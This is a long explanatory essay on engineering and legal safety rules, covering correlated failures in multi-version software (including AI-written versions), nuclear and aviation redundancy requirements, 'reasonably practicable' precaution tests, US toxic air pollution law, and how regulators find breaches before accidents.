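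Voting among several programs can even make failure more likely. If 60% of programmers get a certain input wrong, a single program has a 60% chance of failing on it, a majority vote of three has a 65% chance, and a majority vote of five has a 68% chance. Eckhardt and Lee considered such inputs unlikely.

The result applies to the average pair. A particular pair may do better, since two programs that fail on entirely different inputs never fail together. The formula also assumes that both programmers come from the same population. If two teams work so differently that they find different inputs hard, the covariance between the two levels of difficulty replaces the variance. This covariance can be negative, and the programs then fail together less often than independence predicts. This is one reason to make teams use different methods as well as keeping them apart.

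### Twenty-seven versions of one program

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known experiment on independence. Twenty-seven students at two US universities each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to read simulated radar reflections, check fifteen conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other.

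Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. The sets differed because a common set might have removed the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the answers with those of another program they had good reason to trust.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If failures had been independent, there would have been only about 127 such inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, and the gap was large enough to pass a much stricter test.

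Similar teaching doesn't seem to explain the result, because the shared faults Knight and Leveson had identified all involved students from both universities. In one of these faults, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles. This makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but it can change the answer when a computer rounds its numbers. In another, programmers checked whether three points lay on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero, forgetting that 180 degrees also makes a straight line. Knight and Leveson didn't think the specification was to blame for any of the shared faults. The mistakes fit Eckhardt and Lee's explanation, since they involve the kind of awkward case that many people get wrong.

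### Whether different versions are still worth having

Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped to invent N-version programming, and several former students criticized Knight and Leveson's experiment. They argued that it was a casual classroom exercise, and that a rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults before anyone used the programs. In their own experiment with six versions, they had found very few identical faults.

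In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the relevant measure is whether programs fail on the same input, not how many identical faults they share, since faults in unrelated parts of two programs can make both fail together. They could find no evidence that their critics had tested for this. They also cited a NASA study of 20 programs, which teams at four universities had developed by a method close to the one the critics recommended. That study also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

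This reply comes from one side of the dispute, but it is convincing on the question of independence. The evidence is famous but narrow. Students wrote the programs, which were short, and Knight and Leveson said that the result might not extend to other applications.

Voting can still improve reliability when failures are not independent. In the same experiment, the average program failed on 7 inputs in 10,000, while the average group of three failed on about 4 in 100,000, making it more than ten times as reliable. The published failure counts imply that independent failures would have given a rate of about one in a million, so anyone who assumed independence would have underestimated the group's failure rate by a factor of about forty. Knight and Leveson objected to relying on N-version programming for extremely high reliability, not to using it at all. They also thought that the money might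 be better spent on improved testing or mathematical verification.

Part of the disagreement was about what counts as a failure. One critic argued that a voting system produces a wrong answer only if several versions make the *same* mistake, because otherwise the versions disagree and the system can detect the problem. Knight and Leveson replied that a system which gives no answer when it needs to has also failed. Which view is right depends on whether the system can stop safely. Swedish State Railways used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and turned the signals red if the programs disagreed. An aircraft's flight controls can't stop, so detecting a disagreement helps only if something else can take over.

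AI has made extra versions much cheaper. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with programs written by AI, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 initial tests. On a million inputs, at least two programs failed together 429 times, when 115 would have been expected if they failed independently. Changing the language often made no difference. Of the pairs in different languages in which both programs failed at least once, more than half failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake, made by many programs, was to draw a circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contained them.

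Taking a majority vote among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Ron and colleagues call this strong evidence that the method is useful, but more than half of the individual programs' failures came from a single program, which two better ones can outvote. The worst groups of three failed 419 times, because a vote can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs share.

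### Digital controls in nuclear reactors

A US nuclear reactor's protection system has several redundant divisions, which monitor the reactor and shut it down in an emergency. In older plants, these divisions used analogue electronics with no software. If a plant's owner replaces them with computers that all run the same program, one programming mistake could disable every division at once.

The NRC responds to this danger by requiring diversity, meaning a different way to achieve the same result. It also requires defence in depth, meaning successive layers of protection that would all have to fail before anyone outside the plant came to harm. A 1971 regulation, General Design Criterion 22, requires designers to use diversity "to the extent practical" so that the plant doesn't lose its protection system. This wording was too general to settle what a plant with digital controls needed.

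In 1993 the Commission, the NRC's governing body, adopted a more specific policy with four points:

- The applicant must assess whether the plant has enough diversity and defence in depth.
- It must assume that a common-cause failure disables the digital system during each accident in the plant's safety analysis, and work out what would happen.
- If such a failure could disable a safety function, the plant must have a diverse means of performing that function or a different one that protects the plant. The applicant must document why the same failure is unlikely to disable the diverse means too.
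- The control room must have separate displays and controls, so that operators can start the critical safety functions by hand.

The policy requires the applicant to assume the failure, so the applicant can't avoid the analysis by arguing that its software is excellent. But the analysis may use realistic assumptions about the rest of the plant instead of the worst-case ones that normally apply. The diverse means doesn't have to meet the full standards for safety equipment, as long as it is good enough to work when needed.

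A lower-quality backup can protect a plant better than a duplicate of the main system if it fails for unrelated reasons. Suppose the main system fails once in 1,000 demands. Adding an identical system with a β of 10% brings the chance of losing both to about 1 in 10,000. A cruder backup that fails ten times as often as the identical one, or once in 100 demands, but for unrelated reasons, brings the chance to 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000, which is ten times lower.

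The Commission didn't accept everything its staff proposed in 1993. According to the NRC, it treated detailed demands about the control room, such as the demand that backup controls "shall be hardwired", as general guidance, and the staff were to judge case by case whether they were practical. In 2009 the staff reaffirmed the policy after an industry paper proposed using risk information to avoid the need for diverse systems.

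Industry eventually got much of what it wanted. The NRC's *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (2022) recommended letting applicants use risk-informed arguments, and the Commission approved this with changes in May 2023. Under the new policy, an applicant must still analyse each assumed common-cause failure, but it doesn't need a diverse system if it can show that the failure would add little risk, or that other measures adequately prevent it or limit its effects.

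The NRC's staff limited these arguments because, they said, experience was insufficient to establish confidence in any figure for how often such failures occur. For the most important systems, an applicant therefore has to use a cautious upper value and can't lower its risk estimate by claiming that good design has made the failure rarer. For example, suppose that a certain kind of accident happens once in 1,000 years and the analyst assumes that the digital system then fails once in 100 times. If nothing else can cool the reactor, this adds one in 100,000 to the yearly chance of damaging the core. The applicant can reduce that figure by adding another way to cool the reactor.

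This is a sensible compromise because it lets a plant omit a costly backup where losing the digital system would hardly matter. Its weak point is the upper value, which someone has to choose without much data. The NRC also relies on a judgement about how likely these failures are, even though its *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024) states that traditional methods can't predict this. The guidance places the failures in a category that the NRC defines as accidents "judged to be too unlikely" for full consideration in the design.

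The Commission relaxed the requirement for separate controls further than its staff had recommended. The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, had asked the NRC to accept risk-informed arguments on this point too. The staff refused, because without separate controls a failure of the digital system would prevent operators from running critical safety functions by hand. But the NRC's final *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems* lets an applicant propose a different approach if the plant's design has a "commensurate level of safety". It is hard to see what would be as safe as a control that still works after the digital system fails, except in a reactor that stays safe without human action.

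In July 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed a broad revision of its licensing rules. Applicants could depart from the General Design Criteria, which include the 1971 requirement for diversity, by justifying the departure in the application instead of seeking an exemption. They would still have to maintain adequate defence in depth. The NRC's independent Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards broadly supported the proposal in *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), but warned that removing prescriptive requirements could introduce new vulnerabilities. The committee also questioned draft guidance that treats compliance with existing regulations as automatically providing enough defence in depth. The NRC wrote those regulations for large water-cooled reactors, and the committee doubted that complying with them would still provide enough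 defence in depth for new designs with integrated protection systems and little operating experience.

### Destroying a rocket that goes off course

A launch operator needs a way to stop a rocket that is heading towards people. A flight termination system does this by cutting off the engines or breaking the rocket up. The FAA's rules for these systems, in *Appendix D to Part 417* of the Code of Federal Regulations (2008), combined a risk target with requirements for duplication and separation.

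The risk target was a predicted reliability of 0.999 at 95% confidence, or no more than one failure in 1,000 uses. Showing this by testing alone would take about 3,000 successes in a row, so in practice the operator has to combine estimates for individual parts. Suppose the system has two channels that each fail 3% of the time. If they fail independently, the probability that both fail is 0.03² = 0.0009, and the system meets the target. If 10% of each channel's failures have a common cause that disables both (β = 10%), the probability rises to 0.003 + 0.00073, or about 0.0037, which is nearly four times the limit.

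The other requirements therefore help make the number believable. The system had to be designed so that no single failure could stop it from working or set it off in a way that endangered the public. The operator had to separate the redundant components structurally, electrically and mechanically, and mount them so that whatever destroyed one would not disable the other. The system also had to work independently of the rest of the rocket. It could share a component with another system only if the operator showed that sharing would not make it less reliable.

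Separation doesn't protect against vibration or heat, which can affect the whole rocket. The FAA required margins against both. Components generally had to keep working under vibration at least 6 decibels above the highest predicted level, about four times the power. But the redundancy clause did not require the copies to have different designs, so two identical components could still share a design fault. The FAA adopted new launch rules, Part 450, in 2020 to replace Part 417, so the 2008 text is useful mainly as an example of how to write such a rule.

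### Making the designer show what the copies share

A rule that only requires two of everything is easy to inspect, but a designer can satisfy it without making the system much safer. Four generator controls under one sink would comply, as would two computers running the same faulty program. A design could even comply with a β close to 1, where nearly every failure disables both copies and the second adds almost no protection.

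A better rule would also make the designer list what the copies have in common, such as their location, power supply, software, specification and maintenance crew. The list should include any component that compares their outputs, because an error in a voting system can make supposedly independent computers fail together, as McCormick and colleagues note. For each item, the designer would have to show that losing it leaves at least one copy working, or else provide a different way to do the job. The FAA rightly puts the burden of proof on the applicant by treating several failures as one unless the applicant shows that they are independent.

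No such list will be complete. Few designers would think of a galley sink, and the students' programs sometimes failed together because of faults that looked unrelated. A regulator therefore shouldn't accept the list as proof of independence, or let the designer multiply two small probabilities because of it. The list still gives an inspector specific claims to challenge, and some of the shared causes it reveals will be cheap to remove.

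Diversity is more expensive, since someone has to design, test and maintain two different systems, and each may get less attention than a single system would have. A rule should therefore always require the list, but require a different second system only where a shared fault would cause serious harm and the machine has no safe way to stop. An aircraft in flight needs another system to take over because it can't stop safely, as trains can when a railway turns its signals red.

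## How much precaution is enough

A designer can nearly always add another backup, a thicker shield or a wider gap. If a rule sets a risk target, the designer can stop once the estimated risk falls below it. A rule without a target needs some other stopping point, and regulators mostly use one of these:

- minimise the hazard, as in the FAA's rule on bursting rotors
- take every precaution that is reasonably practicable, leaving one out only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes
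- follow recognised good practice, which is what competent firms in the industry already do
- use the best available technology, which is what the best-protected firms have achieved.

### Four stopping points for one tank

Suppose a factory keeps a poisonous liquid in a tank near some houses. With no precautions, the expected harm from leaks over the factory's life is £10 million, counting deaths and injuries in money. The owner could add five precautions, in this order:

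| Precaution | Cost | Expected harm removed | Cost divided by harm removed | Factories that have it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basin to catch leaks | £0.1 million | £6 million | 0.02 | Nearly all |
| Automatic shut-off valve | £0.5 million | £2 million | 0.25 | Nearly all |
| Second valve, well away from the first | £1.5 million | £1 million | 1.5 | The best few |
| Second steel wall around the tank | £4 million | £0.5 million | 8 | The best few |
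| Moving the tank to an empty site | £40 million | £0.4 million | 100 | None |

If "grossly disproportionate" means costing more than three times the harm removed, the four rules give these results:

| Stopping rule | Precautions required | Total cost | Expected harm left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised good practice | First two | £0.6 million | £2 million |
| Reasonably practicable | First three | £2.1 million | £1 million |
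| Best available technology | First four | £6.1 million | £0.5 million |
| Minimise, read literally | All five | £46.1 million | £0.1 million |

The rules won't always fall in this order. In a careless industry, even the best firms might not have the second valve, and "reasonably practicable" would then require more than "best available technology".

Only the reasonably practicable test uses the figures for expected harm. If the true harm were ten times larger, the steel wall would remove £5 million of harm for £4 million, and this test would require it. Good practice would still require only the first valve, leaving £20 million of expected harm. Good practice and best available technology are convenient where nobody can estimate the probability of an accident, but their requirements don't change if the danger turns out to be greater than people thought.

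Regulators don't usually read "minimise" literally. The FAA's guidance on rotors calls for practical precautions and uses the hazard ratios to check the result.

### Edwards v National Coal Board

The usual meaning of "reasonably practicable" comes from a 1949 English case. A miner, Mr Edwards, died when an unsupported section of an underground road gave way. According to *So Far as is Reasonably Practicable*, only about half of the road had proper supports. The National Coal Board, which ran the mine, argued that shoring up every mine road in the country would cost far too much compared with the risk.

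The court had to decide only about the road in this mine. That made the comparison fairer, because the Coal Board had weighed the cost of work in every mine against the risk of one collapse. The cost of work in every mine should be weighed against the risk of collapse in all of them.

The Coal Mines Act 1911 required the owner to make the roof and sides of travelling roads in a mine secure. CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017) explains that the owner could escape liability only by proving that making them secure was not reasonably practicable. Ruling against the Coal Board, Lord Justice Asquith held that "reasonably practicable" was narrower than "physically possible". The owner had to weigh the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it, and was excused only if the sacrifice was in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

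Written as a formula, an owner may leave out a precaution only if

cost > k × value of the risk reduction

where k is greater than 1. The British workplace regulator, the Health and Safety Executive or HSE, calls k the "proportion factor". It believes that k should rise with the risk, though it admits that no authoritative case settles this, and it has no formula for calculating k. In the tank example, a k of 3 excuses the owner from building the steel wall and a k of 10 does not. The owner's £4 million therefore depends on a number that neither the courts nor the regulator has fixed.

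HSE is more definite about what counts as a cost. The owner may include lost production and the expense of shutting down to install the equipment, but must subtract any savings. The owner's ability to pay doesn't count, so a struggling company must meet the same standard as a rich one. If several options pass the test, the owner must choose the one that leaves the least risk, even if another is much cheaper. An old factory may end up with fewer precautions than a new one, because adding equipment later usually costs more than designing it in.

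HSE thinks that most of its judgements probably involve comparing a firm's precautions with good practice rather than doing this calculation, on the basis that somebody weighed the risks and costs when the practice became established. For everyday hazards, "reasonably practicable" therefore mostly means following recognised good practice. HSE warns, however, that something every firm in an industry does may still not be good practice, and that new technology can raise the standard.

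### "As low as" or "so far as is" reasonably practicable

British engineers often speak of reducing risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Australian safety law uses "so far as is reasonably practicable", or SFAIRP. Some Australian engineers argue that these are different duties.

In a guide for the professional body Engineers Australia, Cranenburgh describes ALARP as setting a tolerable level of risk and adding precautions until the estimated risk falls below it. Under SFAIRP, the engineer instead lists the precautions available against each serious threat and adopts all the reasonable ones. If the owner of the tank regards £5 million of expected harm as tolerable, then on Cranenburgh's account of ALARP the owner can stop after the basin, which leaves £4 million of expected harm, and never fit a £0.5 million valve that would halve that amount.

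*Compliance vs. Due Diligence* (Procter, 2019) bases the case for SFAIRP on what Australian courts do after an accident. They ask whether people could reasonably have foreseen it and whether another precaution should have been in place that would have prevented it. In *Wyong Shire Council v Shirt* (1980), the High Court weighed the size and probability of the risk against the expense, difficulty and inconvenience of acting. In a 1982 case, its chief justice wrote that failing to take an easy, cheap precaution against a foreseeable risk is generally negligent, even if the risk is "perhaps not great". Neither test includes a tolerable level of risk. Australia's rail regulator likewise expects companies to keep reducing risks even after an assessment has labelled them tolerable.

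HSE considers that the two phrases require the same tests, and that the choice between them matters only in legal proceedings, which must use the wording of the statute.

The two sides hardly disagree on the law. HSE doesn't allow a firm to stop at a tolerable level either, since it accepts only gross disproportion as a reason for leaving out a precaution. The Australians' objection is to engineers' habit of using the name ALARP for a risk target, which some European railway standards encourage. The missing valve shows that their complaint is justified.

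They do differ over the proportion factor. Procter is wary of using such factors, or a money value for a life, to reject a precaution, because an engineer can adjust either to get the desired answer. For rare disasters, Procter suggests working out the worst credible accident, listing in order the barriers that would act against it, and asking how much protection one more barrier would add for the effort. This avoids false precision, but the engineer still can't judge whether the effort is worthwhile without some idea of how likely the accident is.

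### How a 1-in-1,000 limit moved into guidance

Even when a regulation requires only what is practical, the guidance often includes a number, as happened in 2024 with the FAA's rule on hidden failures in aircraft systems. For example, a backup valve may stick without anyone noticing until the main valve fails too. The FAA calls a hidden failure "significant" if it would have hazardous or catastrophic effects when combined with one or more other failures or events.

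The FAA first proposed a numerical limit in the regulation itself. Manufacturers would have had to eliminate significant hidden failures unless this was impractical. Any that remained could have no more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of arising between inspections. If meeting that limit was also impractical, the manufacturer would have had to minimise the time the failure stayed hidden.

Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, objected that the limit would apply even where an accident required four or five failures at once. The Canadian and Brazilian regulators wanted the FAA to drop the numerical limit and match the European rule, and the FAA agreed. The final regulation requires manufacturers to eliminate these hidden failures "as far as practical" and otherwise to minimise how long they stay hidden. This duty does not apply if the system would meet the probability limits even with the hidden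 failure present.

The number is now in the guidance, the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*. One accepted way to show that the hidden time is as short as it should be is to meet this condition:

failure rate × time the failure can stay hidden ≤ 1/1,000

For a valve that fails once in 100,000 hours, this means a check at least every 100 hours. A manufacturer can also comply by showing that the failure can't stay hidden for more than one flight. It may exceed the limit if frequent checks would involve complicated work between flights, when mechanics are more likely to make mistakes.

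Before using the number, the manufacturer is supposed to eliminate hidden failures with "current state-of-the-art technology", such as sensors that warn the crew. For any that remain, it should prefer automatic checks to maintenance at long intervals. The guidance on one sentence of regulation therefore combines the words "minimise" and "practical" with a number and something close to a requirement for the best available technology. The number is by far the easiest part to check, so engineers may mistake it for the whole requirement.

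The FAA kept a numerical limit in the regulation for one case, where two failures would cause a catastrophe and either could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer must first show that further protection is impractical. The hidden failures that could combine with a given second failure must then have a total probability of no more than 1 in 1,000. At that limit, the second failure can happen no more than about once in a million hours, since 1/1,000 × 1/1,000,000 gives the usual one in a billion. Applying the strict limit to this case is sensible because the aircraft has the least protection left.

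### Toxic air pollution in the United States

US law on toxic air pollutants offers the best natural comparison between a risk-based rule and a technology-based one. These pollutants can cause cancer, birth defects and other serious illnesses, mostly near the factories that emit them.

Under the Clean Air Act of 1970, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to list each hazardous air pollutant and set limits that protected public health with "an ample margin of safety". This was difficult for many substances that cause cancer, because the EPA couldn't identify a concentration that carried no risk. By 1990 it had listed eight pollutants and set standards for seven of them, including asbestos, mercury and benzene, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the Clean Air Act* (2026). American industry was then emitting more than 2.7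 billion pounds of toxic pollutants a year, according to the EPA's *1990 Clean Air Act Amendment Summary*.

In 1990 Congress listed 189 pollutants and told the EPA to set limits for each type of source. Large existing plants must do at least as well as the average of the cleanest 12% in their industry, or of the best five plants if there are fewer than 30. Suppose an industry has 100 plants, and the cleanest 12 emit an average of 2 grams of solvent per kilogram of product. The limit for every plant can then be no higher than 2 grams, and nobody has to estimate how many cancers this will prevent. New plants must match the best-controlled similar plant. The EPA can set stricter limits after considering the cost, but *Retrospective Analyses Are Hard* (Fraas and Egorenkov, 2018) reports that it has generally required only the minimum.

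Within eight years of setting limits for large plants, the EPA must check once whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It requires further cuts if a person's added lifetime risk of cancer exceeds 1 in 10,000, and it need not act if the risk is below 1 in a million. Between those levels, it can decide whether to act. It must also check at least every eight years whether better technology justifies tighter limits.

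The new law covered far more pollution than the old one, and the EPA has since set standards for well over 100 types of source, but progress was still slow. GAO's 2006 audit, *Clean Air Act*, found that the EPA had finished the standards for large sources about four years late and had not met many requirements for small sources and vehicles.

Congress changed several things at once, so it is hard to attribute the difference to the change of test alone. Congress wrote the list of pollutants itself, so the EPA no longer had to justify adding each one, and it set a schedule. Before 1990, many people had also doubted that toxic air pollution was a widespread problem. But the change of test probably also helped, because the EPA could now set a limit by measuring what existing plants emitted.

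### What happened to emissions and costs

Covering more pollutants doesn't guarantee cleaner air. Fraas and Egorenkov studied five of the most expensive early rules, using emissions that plants reported between 1993 and 2003. They compared plants covered by the rules with plants that weren't, and adjusted for changes in production.

Printing plants cut their emissions by 60% to more than 90%, well above the EPA's forecast. Pulp and paper mills cut theirs by 20% to 33%, compared with the EPA's forecast of 60%. In oil refining, pharmaceuticals and wood furniture, the rules seem to have achieved little or no extra reduction, although in some versions of the analysis the estimates are too imprecise to rule out the reductions the EPA expected. The data were good enough to study only five of the 13 manufacturing industries with such rules.

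Many plants had already begun to clean up for other reasons. From 1988, manufacturers had to report their toxic releases to a public register, and the reported total for air, water and land fell by 37% in five years. Fraas and Egorenkov think that the pulp and paper rule mainly confirmed changes already under way and made the slowest mills catch up. A limit based on what the cleanest plants already do should have roughly this effect.

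A later EPA study, which Fraas and Egorenkov quote, found that the agency had overestimated the same rule's capital cost by 30% to 100%. One reason was that mills had more flexible ways to comply than the EPA had assumed. Another was that some mills closed, which lowered the total spent on compliance but hurt the people who worked there.

Several of the later risk reviews found that the technology limits had been enough. In the dispute that led to *Natural Resources Defense Council v EPA*, the EPA calculated that nobody would face an added cancer risk above 1 in 10,000 under one industry's existing limits, and saw no new technology that called for a change. Notices in the Environmental Law Reporter record similar proposed findings for magnesium refining and chlorine plants that use mercury.

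These reviews suggest that a limit set without a risk estimate can still bring the risk into an acceptable range. But a few examples don't show how often this happens, and 1 in 10,000 is a lenient threshold, a hundred times the 1 in 1 million risk that the EPA may ignore.

The results also depend on politics. In 2024 the EPA tightened its limits for coal-fired power stations, and in February 2026 it repealed the main changes. It estimated that the repeal would save the industry hundreds of millions of dollars and increase emissions of mercury and other heavy metals.

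### The Benzene case

For workplaces, the US Supreme Court required the opposite order, with the risk assessment first. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had lowered the limit for benzene, which causes leukaemia, from 10 parts per million in the air to 1. OSHA's policy was to presume that no exposure to a cancer-causing substance was safe, and so to set the lowest limit that was technically feasible and that the industry could afford. This was close to a best-available-technology rule.

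The Court struck down the new limit in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the Benzene case. The leading opinion, by Justice John Paul Stevens, held that a safe workplace need not be risk-free. OSHA first had to show that workers faced a significant risk that the lower limit would reduce. Stevens did not require scientific certainty, and he allowed OSHA to make cautious assumptions. As rough guides, he wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer is clearly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance significant.

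In a 1981 case about cotton dust, the Court held that once OSHA had shown a significant risk, it could set a limit as strict as was feasible without a full comparison of costs and benefits. OSHA produced a risk assessment for benzene and in 1987 adopted the same limit of 1 part per million.

Requiring the risk assessment first stops an agency from imposing expensive controls on a trivial danger. But it also delays protection. In this case, workers waited seven years after the judgment for a limit that OSHA had already chosen. The requirement is easier to defend for benzene, where researchers can count leukaemia cases among exposed workers, than for a jammed rudder on a new type of aircraft, where a regulator may have little more than engineering judgement. The order in the 1990 air law is better for hazards of that kind, because people get some protection while the evidence accumulates.

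### Cost, innovation and small risks

The common objection that precautionary rules put no limit on cost is true only of "minimise", and only if a regulator takes it literally, as the £40 million spent on moving the tank shows. The other three rules limit cost, but the limits can be high. Under "best available technology", the owner of the tank has to build a wall that costs eight times the value of the harm it prevents.

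Economists often prefer to put a price on the harm or let firms trade permits. Aldy, Auffhammer and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Looking Back at 50 Years of the Clean Air Act* that permit trading has reduced emissions more, and at lower cost, than conventional mandates. This is good evidence for permit trading when pollutants spread widely, but it is less relevant to a tank of poison, because the neighbours gain nothing if the owner pays a distant factory to be safer.

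Another objection is that rules based on current technology discourage better technology. If a regulation requires a specific device, nobody has much reason to develop a better one. If it bases limits on what the best performers achieve, a firm that improves may bring stricter limits on its whole industry, including itself.

The main reply is that regulators can specify a result and update it. The air toxics standards mostly limit emissions, so a plant can change its materials or process instead of buying a particular filter. Every eight years, the EPA reviews whether more efficient or cheaper methods justify tighter limits. But eight years is a long time in a fast-moving industry, and a review may find nothing worth changing. Aldy and colleagues note that researchers have not yet rigorously evaluated specific technology requirements, so neither side can prove much about their effect on innovation.

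In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that precautions create risks of their own, so a principle that forbids every risky action would forbid the precautions too. People also tend to fix on vivid dangers and ignore how unlikely they are. In *A Precautionary-Principled Approach Towards Uncertain Risks*, Vlek notes a related complaint, that the precautionary principle does not compare one risk with another.

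The objection that precaution leads to paralysis is weak against a design requirement, since an owner can comply by building the basin and fitting the valve. British practice also takes competing risks into account. For example, scaffold fans protect passers-by from falling objects, but the workers who install them risk falling. HSE says that the fans should not be installed if the risk to workers would still be greater than the risk to passers-by when both are properly controlled.

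The complaint about wasted effort is harder to answer. Spending £4 million on the steel wall removes £0.5 million of expected harm. The same money would buy shut-off valves for eight factories that had none, and remove £16 million of expected harm. A rule applied to each factory separately doesn't allow that exchange, but the regulator can use rough estimates to require valves everywhere before requiring any factory to build a wall.

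## Finding a breach before anyone is harmed

If a rule requires a shut-off valve, an inspector can check that a factory has one. It is harder to check whether the factory has taken every "reasonably practicable" precaution, or whether an aircraft designer has done enough to "minimize" a hazard. One objection to such rules is that, without a risk target, nobody can establish a breach until someone has been hurt.

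### The argument that only an accident reveals a breach

The objection goes like this:

1. A duty without a number is vague, because words such as "minimise" and "practicable" leave open how much protection is enough.
2. Before an accident, nobody can show that a precaution is insufficient, because there is nothing to measure it against.
3. An accident shows that the precaution was insufficient.
4. So a regulator can establish a breach only after an accident.

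Procter comes close to this view when describing Australian railway law. Courts decide after an accident, case by case and with hindsight, whether a company did everything reasonably practicable, while engineers have to rely on foresight. But this description is of the courts, and Procter adds that the rail regulator accredits companies based on what people know before any accident.

The third premise is wrong as it stands. Any precaution leaves some risk, so an accident can happen even where the designer did everything the law required. After a DC-10 accident that killed 112 people, the NTSB concluded that the plane met the regulations that applied to it.

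Breaches of a risk target are also hard to find before anyone is harmed. A fleet that falls far short of a target of one catastrophe in a billion flight hours may never have a catastrophe, and an aircraft that meets the target could still crash in its first week. Regulators therefore have to judge compliance from the designer's analysis, before there is any record of accidents.

The second premise matters most, and regulators act against it routinely. Each of the following powers is available before anyone is hurt.

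| Legal tool | What the authority must find | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of a US type certificate | The applicant hasn't shown that the design meets the rules, or the design has an unsafe feature | The manufacturer doesn't get approval for the design |
| US airworthiness directive | An unsafe condition exists and is likely to exist or develop in other products of the same design | Operators must inspect, modify or restrict the product |
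| British improvement notice | In the inspector's opinion, someone is breaking safety law, or has done so and is likely to continue or repeat it | The recipient must put it right by a deadline |
| British prohibition notice | In the inspector's opinion, an activity involves a risk of serious personal injury | The activity must stop until the recipient deals with the danger |
| US citation under the general duty clause | The employer has left a recognised, serious hazard that it could feasibly correct | The employer must correct the hazard and may have to pay a penalty |

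### Refusing or correcting an aircraft design

A type certificate is the FAA's approval of an aircraft's design. Under Part 21 of the US aviation regulations, the applicant must show that the design meets every applicable requirement, and the FAA must find that no feature makes the aircraft unsafe. If a manufacturer can't show that it has taken practical precautions against a bursting rotor, the FAA can refuse the certificate without proving that a burst would ever bring the aircraft down. This is a strong power, but the FAA's quick acceptance of Douglas's assurance about the DC-10 showed that it depends on how closely the agency examines the applicant's claims.

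After approval, the FAA can also issue airworthiness directives (14 CFR Part 39), which are binding orders to correct an unsafe condition. To issue one, it must find that the condition exists in a product and is likely to exist or develop in others of the same design. An operator that ignores a directive breaks the law every time it flies the aircraft.

The FAA can issue a directive without showing that the manufacturer broke a rule, because an aircraft that met every requirement when the FAA certified it can still turn out to have a dangerous flaw. Many directives follow accidents, but an accident isn't necessary. For example, the FAA based its 2025 proposal to inspect more Pratt & Whitney engines on a new analysis of flaws in the metal.

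### Stopping dangerous work in Britain

HSE's *Types of notice* describes the two main orders that British inspectors can give workplaces. One is the improvement notice, which an inspector issues for a breach of the law. The inspector must name the legal provision, give reasons and allow at least 21 days to fix the breach. An appeal suspends the notice until a tribunal decides the appeal or the recipient withdraws it.

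An inspector can issue a prohibition notice even if nobody has broken the law. The inspector needs only to believe, on reasonable grounds, that an activity involves, or will involve once it starts, a risk of serious personal injury. The notice can take effect at once, and an appeal doesn't suspend it unless the tribunal agrees. The original 1974 text, *Prohibition notices*, allowed a notice to take immediate effect only if the inspector thought the danger was imminent, but Parliament has since repealed that condition.

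The lack of a commonly expected precaution, such as qualified staff, can help justify a prohibition notice if nothing else is keeping the risk down. The inspector therefore doesn't need to calculate a probability.

When an HSE inspector can see a danger but can't easily name the reasonable step the firm has missed, the existence of the risk should be enough to uphold the inspector's notice, according to HSE's guidance to inspectors, *Drafting notices*. If the firm appeals, it has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. Where a company must submit a safety case, a written argument that its plant will be safe, HSE can reject the design or stop further work before the plant opens.

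Inspectors use notices far more often than prosecutions. In 2024–25, HSE issued more than 4,400 notices, including about 1,200 prohibitions, and completed 246 prosecutions. Gordons' *HSE provides enforcement insight in its Annual General Meeting* (2026) reports a similar number, 250, for the most recent year. Some notices follow accidents, so these figures don't show how many breaches inspectors found before anyone was harmed.

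An inspector who acts early can also be wrong. In April 2013, inspectors visited a Chevron platform in the North Sea, decided that corrosion had made the stairways to the helicopter deck unsafe, and issued a prohibition notice. Chevron removed the metalwork and had it tested. All of it passed the British Standard strength test except one panel, which an inspector had damaged by hitting it with a fire axe to see how corroded it was.

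The tribunal cancelled the notice, and the UK Supreme Court agreed in *HM Inspector of Health and Safety v Chevron North Sea Limited* (2018) that the tribunal could use test results that the inspector couldn't have had at the time. The court also held that the inspector had been fully justified in issuing the notice, and that the chance of correction on appeal might make inspectors less hesitant to act.

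The case is awkward for inspectors, but it also undermines the second premise of the objection, because engineers settled whether the stairs were strong enough with a load test, without anyone being hurt. However, Chevron had to deal with a notice against stairs that were safe. The court acknowledged that a prohibition notice can disrupt a business and damage its reputation, and that an inspector can't withdraw one that has taken immediate effect, even if new evidence is completely convincing.

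### Prosecuting a possibility of danger

A conviction is more serious than a notice requiring someone to change something, but British courts have also allowed convictions where no one was injured. Section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that their activities don't expose the public to health or safety risks.

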